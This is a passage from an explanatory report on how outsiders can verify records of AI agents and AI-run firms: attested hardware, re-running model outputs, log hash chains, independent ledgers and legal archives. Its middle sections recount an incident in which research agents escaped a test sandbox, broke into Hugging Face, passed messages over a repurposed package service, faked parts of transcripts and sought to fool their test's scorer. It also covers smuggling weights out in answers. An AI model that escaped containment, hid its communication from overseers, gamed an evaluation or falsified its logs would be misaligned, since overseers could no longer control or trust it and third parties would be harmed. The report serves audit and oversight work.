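| Asad and Grunseid | Answering requests, one accelerator, software as shipped | About 35% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight accelerators | 10% to 13% |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering requests, 7-billion-weight model | 15% |
| Wang and colleagues | Answering requests, 30-billion-weight model | 17% |

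Wang and colleagues report speed losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, but they divide the loss by the slower speed, while the table divides it by the normal speed. The signed statement adds little delay. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a full attestation, and a firm does not need to repeat it for every answer.

These tests measured speed, not security. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, assumed the protection worked. Wang and colleagues ran their tests with Secure Boot, a safeguard against unapproved startup software, switched off. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), makers have tended to give up resistance to physical attack for low overhead. That is a serious weakness if the firm owns the machine and can open the case. Agents that rent a server in someone else's building can't easily do so, so attestation is more convincing for rented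 hardware, provided the host is honest.

Even perfect attestation covers only the machine that signs the record. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) grade evidence by who could have altered it. Attested records get the top grade because they are hard to fabricate or alter later, but the grade doesn't show what a record covers. A firm could keep one attested server for inspectors and run its business on ten others.

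A customer can narrow this gap by demanding a signed statement with every contract that the agent sends. The firm could still draft the contract with another model and tell the attested one to repeat it word for word. The statement therefore also has to cover the attested model's input, and someone has to read that input.

### Re-running answers on the deposited copy

An outsider who holds the whole model can test the firm's answers without special hardware. The firm logs each input, its output and the seed, a number that fixes the software's random choices as it writes. The outsider then runs the input and output through the deposited copy to check whether the copy would have produced the same output.

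The results rarely match perfectly even when everyone is honest, because accelerators round numbers and the order of the calculations can vary. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite a test in which 1,000 identical runs of one model produced 80 different outputs. Their method allows for this noise. For each possible next token *i*, the software computes

z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i

where ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, g_i is a random number set by the seed, and T is the temperature, which sets how much the randomness counts. The software then picks the token with the highest z. If the checker's copy picks token *v* but the firm's log shows token *c*, the size of the disagreement is

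δ = z_v − z_c

When the two agree, δ is zero. The checker averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest machines.

With the seed fixed, over 98% of tokens matched. The method could tell a model with weights cut to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens, roughly half a page. Detecting that the model's working memory had been compressed to 8 bits typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For the largest model, with 30 billion weights, the standard score did not reliably detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest comparison runs came from different types of accelerator. Using the same hardware and software for the tested and comparison runs solved the problem. Checking also takes less computation than answering, because a model can process finished text three to five times faster than it can write it.

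Song objects that this doesn't help the customers of a closed model, who lack the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed. An escrow holder could have all three, but would need enough hardware to run the model. Asad and Grunseid put the usable memory of a B200 GPU at 183 GB, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six of them just to hold the weights.

The weights could also leak from the holder. An attacker who controls the server can even smuggle them out by hiding pieces in the model's ordinary answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect this by re-running the model on a separate server with its own hardware and software. If the suspect is the firm itself, an outsider should own that server.

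Re-running tests only the answers in the sample. If a firm uses another model for one answer in 1,000, a checker who re-runs 500 random answers has about a 39% chance of picking at least one of them, and needs to re-run about 3,000 for a 95% chance. A retrained model may also give the same answer as the original almost every time. If someone has taught it to favor one supplier, the checker should re-run the purchasing decisions first rather than a random sample.

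The log comes from the firm, which could leave out awkward entries or supply inputs it never used. *IMMACULATE* (2026) deals with part of this problem. The provider publishes a fingerprint of its model and, with each answer, gives the user a commitment to the scores behind it. An auditor later checks answers at random. The scores take up about 1 KB per token, so a firm that generates 100 million tokens a day would have to keep about 100 GB for each day's output until the deadline for requesting an audit.

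### Proofs without the weights

In principle, a firm can prove mathematically that the model it committed to produced an answer, without showing anyone the weights. In practice, this has been too slow to use. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that, for a 13-billion-weight model, the proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days, plus 23 days of preparation.

Newer systems save time by proving only a sample of the calculation. Lim and Yong split one run of a 70-billion-weight model into 163 pieces and proved five of them, the two ends and three random pieces from the middle. Generating the proof took 21 minutes, not counting the run itself. A single faulty piece in the middle had about a 1.9% chance of being selected for proof. Lim and Yong also had to simplify the model's arithmetic to prove it. In a separate test, a simplified version matched the original's most likely next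 token only about 85% of the time.

Song, an independent researcher, instead builds proofs around the arithmetic that providers use. By default, the system accepts an answer even if just under half of the computing was wrong. Lowering that limit to a tenth takes about 6.6 times as many samples. Song says the proof shows that the provider has a correct calculation for the answer, but not which chips ran it. The longest proof times in the preprint are for small models, such as about 450 seconds for one with 0.6 billion weights.

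### Published weights

A firm that publishes its weights places them outside its control more thoroughly than any escrow agreement could. Thousands of people may hold copies that the firm can't alter or recall, and anyone can compute the file's fingerprint or study the model.

The firm's own service may still run something else. Moonshot AI, which developed the open model Kimi K2, compared the versions served by hosting companies with a reference version. According to Karvonen and colleagues, some were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference in how they used tools. The difference could come from a fault, a cheaper setup or both. Because the weights are public, a customer can investigate by sending questions with the randomness turned off and re-running the answers on a trusted copy. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on companies that host Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model.

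Few firms will publish a model that gives them an advantage over their competitors. A firm also can't take back a published model if it later finds the model dangerous.

### OpenAI's claim to have removed copies

A developer that keeps its weights private can at least try to withdraw a model. OpenAI tried this after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. According to its August technical report, the company isolated the affected family of internal research checkpoints (saved versions of a model) in restricted storage, removed available copies from their original research locations, and began "rekeying" the checkpoints, which presumably means encrypting them with new keys.

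An outsider could confirm much of the isolation. An inspector could enter the storage system, compute the fingerprints of the files and compare them with fingerprints deposited before the incident. Without an earlier deposit, the inspector would have to rely on OpenAI to identify the right files. Access records could show who has opened the files since, but they would be OpenAI's own unless a cloud company runs the storage. An outsider who held one of the new encryption keys would have real custody of the isolated files, because OpenAI couldn't open them alone.

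The removal is much harder to confirm. A cloud company could show that someone deleted particular files from its storage, and an inspector could see that the original locations are empty. Neither could rule out a copy in a backup or on a researcher's laptop. *Unlearning at Scale* describes the same limit in its own deletion procedure, which shows that data is gone from one store but not that it is gone from backups, caches or other checkpoints. *ZK-APEX* (2025), a system for proving that someone has changed a model as instructed, isn't designed to prove that the old weights are gone, since an archived copy may remain on the device.

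OpenAI words this carefully, referring to "available copies" and "original research locations" without claiming that no other copies exist. Its timeline shows how difficult the search was. The company reported that it had shut down all work with the model family and locked the weights by 23 July, but on 29 July it shut down another checkpoint it had since found. The report calls this checkpoint "low-traffic", so it was still in use. An unused copy would probably have been harder to find.

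OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate "key findings", and worked with two AI safety research groups, METR and Redwood Research, on an assessment of the models' behavior. The descriptions of this work don't mention an inventory of copies.

On 25 July OpenAI also stopped training and running models derived from the one at issue. Each derivative has its own fingerprint, unrelated to the parent's, so an outsider searching for the parent's fingerprint would miss them all. Replacing a model raises a similar difficulty. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) looks at proofs that a company has removed someone's data from a model, but finds no way to verify that users are getting the updated version.

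A deposited fingerprint can still expose a false claim of deletion if a whistleblower or a leak later produces a matching file. Changing a single weight prevents a match, so a full deposited copy would be better for recognizing altered versions. But the outsider would then hold a copy of the model that the firm says it has deleted.

Attested execution could make later deletion more credible if the firm uses it from the start. The weights would be encrypted whenever they were outside the protected machines, and an outsider would release the key only to machines running approved software. Destroying the key would then make every encrypted copy useless. If the firm trains the model itself, training would also have to run inside the protected machines, where Asad and Grunseid measured a 10% to 13% loss of speed.

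## Messages in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Extra copies of a message make a checker's job easier, unlike secret copies of a model, which make it harder. Sending a message usually gives someone else a copy, and the sender can't change or delete a copy that an outsider holds.

If an agent that runs a shop emails a supplier to cancel an order and later denies it, the supplier still has the email, and the supplier's mail provider probably has a record of when it arrived. If the agent instead tells the shop's purchasing agent to cancel the order, through a program on the shop's own server, then the sender, recipient and carrier all belong to the shop, and nobody else has a copy. The law requires some firms, including American stockbrokers, to archive their business messages, even those between colleagues.

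### What recipients and carriers hold

A recipient has the full text of an email but could edit it. Many mail servers add a digital signature to each outgoing email, so if a supplier changes "100 boxes" to "1,000 boxes" in an order it received, the signature no longer matches the text. Checking the signature requires a public key that the sender's domain publishes and may later withdraw, so the supplier should check it soon.

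A carrier, such as a telephone company, usually knows that a message was sent but not what it said. American telephone companies must keep billing records of toll calls for 18 months. A checker can therefore get the list of contacts from the carrier and ask those contacts what the agent told them. This works only for carriers the checker knows about.

The recipient's copy of a message shows what the agent said, but the agent may have been lying. For example, an email telling a supplier that "payment went out this morning" does not show that the payment was made.

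### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's agents broke into its systems after leaving the isolated environment meant to contain them during a test of their hacking skills. The records of what they did were scattered:

| Record | Who held it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Whose agents they were |
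| The agents' logs on a machine they had taken over | A customer of the cloud company Modal, then partly Hugging Face | What the agents did elsewhere |
| Stolen credentials and other files in a storage account | An outside storage platform | Whose agents put them there |
| The agents' messages to each other | OpenAI | Messages sent by other routes |
| Transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI | Actions that were missing or faked |

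Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. The company had a log of more than 17,000 events and could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model it ran on. It suggested either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without any. In fact, most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model.

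Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the timeline's summary, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The true total may be higher, because the timeline includes only the actions that Hugging Face could recover. Most of the detail came from the machine the agents had taken over and used as a base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from it while fighting off the intrusion, then matched them with logs from its own platform.

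The agents had administrator rights on that machine and could have altered its logs, so the logs weren't an independent record even though they were outside OpenAI's control. Hugging Face's logs are better evidence, although the agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. An action is more credible if it appears in both sets of logs, because the agents would have had to fake it consistently in both.

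### The match on 20 July

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its agents were involved. Two days later, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its systems, but OpenAI says nothing at that point linked the alert to Hugging Face.

The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI on 20 July. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from a storage account that the agents had used on an outside platform, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion, and that its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname (network name) of an OpenAI service. OpenAI publicly admitted its role the next day. Willison (2026) calls the discovery his favourite detail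 in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a reconstruction based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference.

The credentials are the strongest part of the match because they are long, random strings, which two investigations are very unlikely to both find by chance. The hostname alone would have been weaker evidence, because an attacker can plant another company's name in a log, and OpenAI's name might have appeared for innocent reasons, since it was a Hugging Face customer.

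OpenAI might have identified its agents without Hugging Face's reply, since it already had the stolen credentials. Hugging Face had a hostname that pointed to OpenAI, though OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face noticed it. The companies identified the agents quickly because both were willing to share and compare what they had.

### The message board inside OpenAI

Hugging Face's logs didn't include most of what the agents wrote to each other. The agents had turned a service that supplied them with software packages into a message board, and OpenAI hosted that service.

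Most of what outsiders know about the board comes from three researchers at METR and Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The count comes from a copy of the service's storage that OpenAI says it made on 20 July. According to the methods section, which Redwood Research also published, the copy held about 20 million files and folders. About 1.2 million had names beginning with "zz", which the agents used to mark their messages. Most were fragments of larger files, and the researchers pieced them together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. They believe most of the rest made up a few thousand more messages and a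 few hundred more files.

The researchers got this material because OpenAI invited them. They signed an agreement on 29 July and spent six days at the company, over three visits, on these terms:

- They had to answer seven agreed questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. The earlier message boards and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope.
- They could ask for data, but they couldn't search OpenAI's systems or query the main model.
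- OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100.
- They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 in free credits to run its models.

The investigators used those credits mainly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records, although it was one of the two models in the attack. They say they can't rule out that it misled them. They also admit they weighed the risk that a harsh report would discourage companies from inviting investigators, but they stand by their conclusions. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, apart from the redactions noted in the report.

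OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit it supplied 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. The simpler search gave OpenAI less control over which transcripts were included, though OpenAI still ran it.

The researchers then checked the transcripts against the board by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because the test started with messages on the board, it could find missing transcripts but not messages missing from the board. The researchers saw agents try to edit or delete messages and found no case where one succeeded, but they couldn't rule it out. Both records came from OpenAI, so the comparison guards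 better against tampering by the agents than against selective disclosure by the company.

OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its package service. The agents also left files for each other on Hugging Face and another outside service. Those services could have kept copies of the files, even though both the sender and the recipient were OpenAI's agents.

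The agents' messages and reasoning also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had a good record of what the agents did, and inferred mainly from this, probably wrongly, that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the messages and reasoning that, within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer.

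### Warnings OpenAI already had

Seeing the messages wasn't enough to stop the attack. OpenAI's staff had come across the message boards, or the damage the agents were doing, several times before it began:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have.
- **27 June.** A security alert led responders to agents that were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.
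- **5 July.** After the service failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and similar tests resumed on 7 July.

The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than six weeks after the first sighting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the 5 July incident didn't know about the board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

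This is a serious objection to relying too heavily on outside records. OpenAI had an accurate inside record, and its people had read parts of it, but the information didn't reach the staff who could have acted on it. A copy in an outsider's archive would have helped only if the outsider had read it and could stop the test.

Hugging Face was in a better position to notice the intrusion because the agents were attacking its own systems. It detected the intrusion and announced it within days. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI didn't know what its agents had done until a week afterwards. But a victim's records start only when the attack reaches it, so Hugging Face could not have warned anyone in May.

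The older messages are also harder for outsiders to examine. OpenAI says that rebuilding the package service after 5 July cleared the message board as a side effect. It says in its technical report that responders preserved the old storage when they took the service offline, so the messages may survive, but only OpenAI would have them.

### Compelling a company to hand over messages

The researchers depended on an invitation, but public authorities can press for more information. Senator Josh Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Around the same date, California's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, 2026, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*).

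California has since sued OpenAI. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report based on NBC News, says the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times but made only 27 cases public. No court has tested this claim, and the figure depends on what counts as losing control. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*.

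A subpoena can force a company to hand over messages that it kept, but not ones that no longer exist, such as those cleared from the message board.

### Archives that the law requires

Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires American brokers to keep messages about their business, both within the firm and with customers, for three years, even if no one has asked for them. Brokers must keep the messages easily accessible for the first two years.

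The rule long required firms to keep electronic records in storage that nobody could overwrite or erase. In October 2022 the SEC also allowed systems that record every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an examiner can recreate the original.

The same amendments made outsiders less necessary. A broker that kept its records only electronically used to need an outside party with access to them that promised to give them to regulators on request. A senior executive of the broker can now make that promise instead. The older arrangement is safer for an AI-run broker, because the executive may have to rely on the firm's agents to find the records. The strongest version of that arrangement automatically copies each message to an outside archive when it is sent. The outsider still gets only a deposited copy, but the agent that sent a message can't decide afterwards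 whether to deposit it.

Even a perfect archive covers only the messages that pass through it. In September 2022 the SEC announced that 15 brokers and an affiliated investment adviser would pay more than $1.1 billion in total because their staff, including supervisors and senior executives, had discussed business in text messages on personal devices. By late 2024 the SEC had charged more than 100 firms and imposed over $2 billion in penalties for similar failures. The firms' archives may have worked as designed, since staff had not sent these messages through them.

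An archive could be tested against messages collected from outside it, as in the SEC's investigation of the 16 firms. The firms collected messages from the personal devices of a sample of their bankers and traders, and found some that the archives had missed, which a search of the archives alone would not have shown.

An AI agent may be able to communicate outside a firm's official channels by opening an email account or, like OpenAI's agents, leaving messages on a service meant for something else. An archive connected to the firm's official chat program would have captured none of the 70,000 messages and files on the board. To capture all of the agents' messages at an AI-run firm, an outsider would have to control which services the agents can reach and archive everything that passes through each one.

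A checker can also pick messages at random from the agents' transcripts and look for each one in the archive. This works only if the transcripts are complete, which is doubtful if the agents' own software writes them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked parts of about 7% of the transcripts they examined, though all the faking they saw was small in scale.

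## Activity logs and who writes them

An agent's activity log lists its actions in order, from the requests it received to the payments it made. In an AI-run firm, the log covers far more of the daily business than bank statements or customers' emails do. But usually only the software that runs the agent writes to the log.

### How a run becomes a log

The model inside an agent only produces text. Suppose a customer asks a shop for a refund. The shop's harness, the software that runs the agent, sends the model the customer's message, the agent's standing instructions and a list of tools. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its settings, such as "refund, order 311, €40". The harness reads the call, passes the request to the card company and adds the company's reply to the text the model receives next. This repeats until the task is finished.

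The harness can record each step as it happens. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes a format for such logs, with entries for the prompts, the model's reasoning and replies, and each tool call with its result. Even a full log covers only the session, not its outcome.

A log can also be wrong without anyone falsifying it. A harness may fail to run a command the model requested, or may return only part of the output (*Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents*, 2026). Software between the harness and the tool can change a command. According to *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), the usual transcript holds only the text the agent sent and the result that came back. If a fault turned €40 into €4, the shop's log might still show a call for €40. The card company would have the actual amount, but only for that step.

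### Sixteen frameworks with one writer

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, the software packages that supply harnesses. They found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three frameworks kept a log in which entries are only added, but the framework's own software writes it. The other thirteen kept no such log.

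The finding comes from AI models reading code. Claude Sonnet 5 read each framework three times and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another company, DeepSeek V4 Pro, repeated the audit and also found no such record. Nobody re-judged the main finding by hand, but two people re-judged other parts of the audit and agreed with the model on 26 of 33 verdicts, just under the 80% standard the team had set.

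The sample is also biased, since it includes only frameworks with public source code, most of them for programming work, and four of the sixteen are nearly dormant. A commercial platform for running businesses might keep better records, although a customer would have to ask for proof.

### Hash chains and outside checkpoints

The easiest protection to add to a log is a hash chain. The software computes a fingerprint of the first entry, then computes each later fingerprint from the new entry and the previous fingerprint together:

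h₁ = H(entry 1)

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

Here H is the fingerprint function. Each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it. If someone changes a refund in entry 2 from €40 to €400, h₂ and every fingerprint after it change. A checker who recomputes the chain will find that it no longer matches.

The chain alone doesn't stop the firm from rewriting its own log. The firm holds every entry, so it can change entry 2, recompute all the later fingerprints in a moment and hand over a chain that passes verification. It can also cut off the last ten entries, which leaves a shorter but valid chain.

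A firm can make later changes to its log detectable by regularly sending the log's latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as a public timestamping service, perhaps every hour. If the firm then changes or removes an entry from before that checkpoint, the log will no longer lead to the fingerprint the outsider holds. The firm can still revise entries made since the last checkpoint. It could also keep two versions of the log and send a checkpoint from each to a different outsider, so the outsiders should publish or compare what they receive.

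A checkpoint can show that a firm hasn't changed its log since the checkpoint was made, but not that the log was accurate when written. Dai and colleagues tested this by modifying the harness of aider, a programming agent, to falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14 it added a sentence to the reply, which the model never wrote, reporting that all the tests had passed. The log's hash chain verified in all 28 runs because the harness had computed it from the false log. Hourly checkpoints would not have helped, since the outsider would have received fingerprints of the same false log.

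*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a hash chain with checkpoints on a public blockchain, but explicitly does not aim to guarantee that the log is complete. *HANSARD* (2026) can reveal some missing entries because it numbers events at points that an agent has to pass, such as tool calls. A gap in the numbers shows that an entry has disappeared, as with pre-numbered receipts. An event that never passes one of these points gets no number and leaves no gap.

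A checker can also count the events that should be in the log. Brömme defines coverage as

C = expected events found in the log / events expected

If the card company lists 40 payments and the log has 38 of them, coverage is 95%. The expected number has to come from outside the log, because a checker who took it from the log would expect 38, find 38 and report 100%.

### What readers miss in a false log

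Dai and colleagues also tested whether a careful reader could spot a false log from its contents. Five harnesses each ran fourteen programming tasks twice, for 140 runs. The researchers copied 115 of the logs and made one change to each copy, removing an entry, adding one or rewriting one (turning a failed test into a passed one, for example). Claude Sonnet 5, shown both versions side by side, could not reliably pick out the altered one more often than chance.

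Three AI models then read each version without seeing the other. Twenty people also took part, with three reading each version and the majority deciding.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most changes, but it also raised a false alarm on two in five unaltered logs. Claude did best overall but still missed half of the changes.

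Missing entries were especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked directly whether the aider logs were faithful, Claude called 7 of the 14 logs with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek doubted honest logs more often than incomplete ones. Claude noticed the invented sentence more easily, calling all 14 logs that contained it unfaithful. DeepSeek called 11 of those 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of the 14 honest logs, so it could not tell them apart. When the researchers asked only what had happened in the run, even Claude quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report all 14 times.

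Logs are still useful for finding out what went wrong. With the log, the three models correctly named the fault behind a task in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less from the finished code alone. However, each model overstated the share of its quotations that rested on something besides the agent's own words, by 18 to 55 percentage points. An AI model that reviews an agent's log for an owner may therefore give a correct diagnosis but exaggerate the evidence for it.

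### A second writer outside the harness

A harness can leave things out of its log, but it can't do its work without sending text to the model and starting programs on the computer. Dai and colleagues placed recorders at both points. One copied every request to the model and every reply, and the other listed each program that started and each file that changed. Together these records formed a ledger outside the harness, kept by a second writer.

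A program then compared the ledger with the harness's log in both directions. It treated entries found only in the ledger as omissions, and entries found only in the log as invented or altered. These checks test completeness and occurrence, as does comparing a shop's books with its card payments.

The team first published the study in September 2026 and ran its strictest test that November. It fixed the comparison rules in advance, then ran three harnesses 84 times with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the model. Of 66 altered logs, the comparison caught 64:

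- all 19 with an invented entry,
- 16 of 17 with a rewritten entry,
- 29 of 30 with a missing entry.

The rule found no invented or altered entries in any of the 84 untouched logs. A rule that never raised an alarm would do the same, so the team also tested it on 199 untouched logs from this test and an earlier one, each paired with a ledger from the wrong run. It raised an alarm on every one.

The earlier test shows why the team fixed the rules in advance. The comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations, but with only the exceptions the team had listed beforehand, it also flagged 37 of 115 untouched logs. Most of these false alarms came from the last tool result of a run, which the harness logs but never sends back to the model. After the team added exceptions for such cases, only one false alarm remained, but that figure is less convincing because the team had already seen the logs.

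The ledger's essential contents took up about 1.08 times as much space as the logs it checked, though the team's storage method used 2.78 times as much. The recorder added about a millisecond to each call to the model.

### Missing entries that nobody planted

The comparison also revealed omissions that the researchers hadn't introduced. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model for a single call, but it left both the reply and the rejection out of the saved log, which still looked complete.

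With GPT-5.5, the unmodified SWE-agent's log was missing 37 of 412 tool calls, across 19 of 28 runs. Of these, 21 belonged to groups of calls, 14 contained a setting that the harness doesn't accept, and two remain unexplained. The harness had refused most of the missing calls, so they were mainly attempts rather than completed actions. Attempts can still matter in a business, for instance if an agent tries five times to pay a supplier that its owner has blocked.

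The checks found that 33 of 365 unaltered logs would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A reader could not have told from a log whether it was misleading.

### Where the second writer's view ends

The tests covered only programming tasks of at most seven minutes, in five harnesses. Even there, the ledger missed two alterations in the November test. One changed "failed" to "passed" in the last tool result, which never went back to the model. The other recorder had the program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded, but not its text output.

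A harness can also give the model false results. In another experiment, Dai and colleagues modified a harness to change a failed test result to a pass before it reached the model or the log. The ledger of model traffic therefore contained the false result too, and could not have exposed the change on its own. The exit codes exposed it in all 11 runs in which it occurred.

The team also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add an undetectable false entry to each of 100 logs. All 65 attempts to add new text failed. The 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence all succeeded, because the rules only checked whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. A stricter version of the rules stopped all 50 attempts in the second round, but it would also have flagged 2 of 21 honest logs from one harness.

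In a business, the recorders would capture even less of what matters. They might show that the refund program started and ended normally, but only the card company could confirm that the money went out.

### Three emails in the log and four at the gateway

An owner often wants to know whether a rule held for a whole month. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, asks which records could settle a claim such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao first restates the claim precisely. For every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, a signed-in person must have approved that recipient and that file beforehand.

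Zhao invented this example for teaching and did not run an agent. In it, a firm has three records with different writers. The agent writes its own log, an approval server records what people approved, and a mail gateway records every external email as it leaves. The agent's log has a valid signature and hash chain, but it lists three external emails while the gateway's record lists four.

| Email | Agent's log | Approval server | Finding |
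|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sent, with a reference to an approval | Approved beforehand | Followed the rule |
| Second | Sent, with a confirmation in the agent's chat window | No approval | Broke the rule |
| Third | Sent, with no approval mentioned | Log for that hour lost | Undecided |
| Fourth | No entry | No approval | Undecided |

The gateway recorded the delivery of all four emails. The fourth looks like a violation that the agent hid, but the log may have dropped the entry by accident, or a person may have sent the email from the same account. The case stays open until something identifies the sender, such as a gateway record of which program connected.

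The second email refutes the claim, even if records for other emails were lost. The agent's log shows that it sent the email, the gateway's log shows the delivery, and the approval server, if its log is complete, would have recorded any approval. The confirmation in the chat window doesn't count because the agent's own software recorded it and the rule requires an approval on the server.

Supporting the claim that every email was approved takes much more evidence. The checker has to match each email to an approval and have good reason to believe that no other emails were sent. If the checker knows of 500 emails sent in March, matching 499 would not be enough, and neither would matching all 500 if another email could have been sent by a different route.

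### Why the log alone can't settle the claim

Zhao proves this with a simple model of the firm. In the model, the agent and the team that runs it write their own records and may leave actions out, but never record an action that the agent didn't take. An independent writer, such as the gateway, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the firm's agent can't alter those records. A checker reads all the records and labels the claim supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls a checking rule sound if it never supports a false claim or contradicts a true one.

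Suppose two possible histories of March would leave exactly the same records, but the claim is true in one and false in the other. A rule that reads only those records must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in one history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the other, so a sound rule can only answer "undecidable" (the same-records lemma).

Now suppose the checker has only the agent's log, in which every email has an approval. For any history that fits this log and in which the claim is true, there is another that differs only in that the agent sent one unapproved email and left it out of the log. The claim is false in the second history, but the records are the same, so by the lemma no sound rule can support the claim. The same argument works with other records, as long as an unapproved email could be added to any history without changing the independent records.

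Signatures and outside checkpoints don't reveal emails that the agent leaves out of its log, because they only protect the entries it submits. A gateway can make these omissions detectable, because each additional email changes an independent record. The checker still needs approvals for all the emails and a gateway that nothing can bypass.

A sound rule in this sense withholds support whenever a hidden email is possible, however unlikely. Auditors usually work with less than certainty, and Zhao leaves out sampling and how large an error must be to matter. If an agent that broke the rule would usually leave some trace in its log, a clean log is some evidence that it complied. The lemma rules out certainty, but it doesn't measure how strong that evidence is.

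### If the assumptions fail

**Agents can bypass the gateway.** An agent might send a file through a personal webmail account, much as OpenAI's agents used a package service for messages, and the firm's mail gateway would have no record of it. In the November test, Dai and colleagues confined each harness so that it could reach only their recorder, and no other outside connection succeeded in 84 runs. A firm's agents have to reach banks, suppliers and customers, so it can't work under such tight limits and would need a separate recorder on every permitted route.

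In Zhao's example, other teams at the same firm run the gateway and the approval server. That separation may be enough if the concern is a single agent or the people who run it. In an AI-run organization, those teams may consist of agents that answer to the same management, and then they would not be independent. A mail company outside the firm would be a better choice to write the logs.

The ledger in the Hearsay study has the same weakness, since whoever runs the database could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues therefore retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and the copies matched the ledger byte for byte. This check isn't always available. For two other harnesses tested later, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. A firm that runs an open model on its own computers would have no provider copies to compare with its ledger.

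Zhao's model assumes that agents don't log actions they never took, although Wijk and colleagues found some faked content in agents' transcripts. The coverage argument holds without this assumption, because it needs only an agent that can leave something out. The refutation is weaker without it, because the gateway shows only that the second email left the agent's account, and the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. If agents can invent entries, a checker would want another record that identifies the sender before calling the email a violation by the agent.

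An invented approval or email is easier to catch, because it would have no match in the independent records.

### Four grades of evidence

Ghanem and Al-Bander grade records from 0 to 3 by the strongest tampering that a checker could still detect.

| Grade | Kind of record | What could still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent changes it |
| 1 | A log controlled by the operator or provider | The operator or provider rewrites it |
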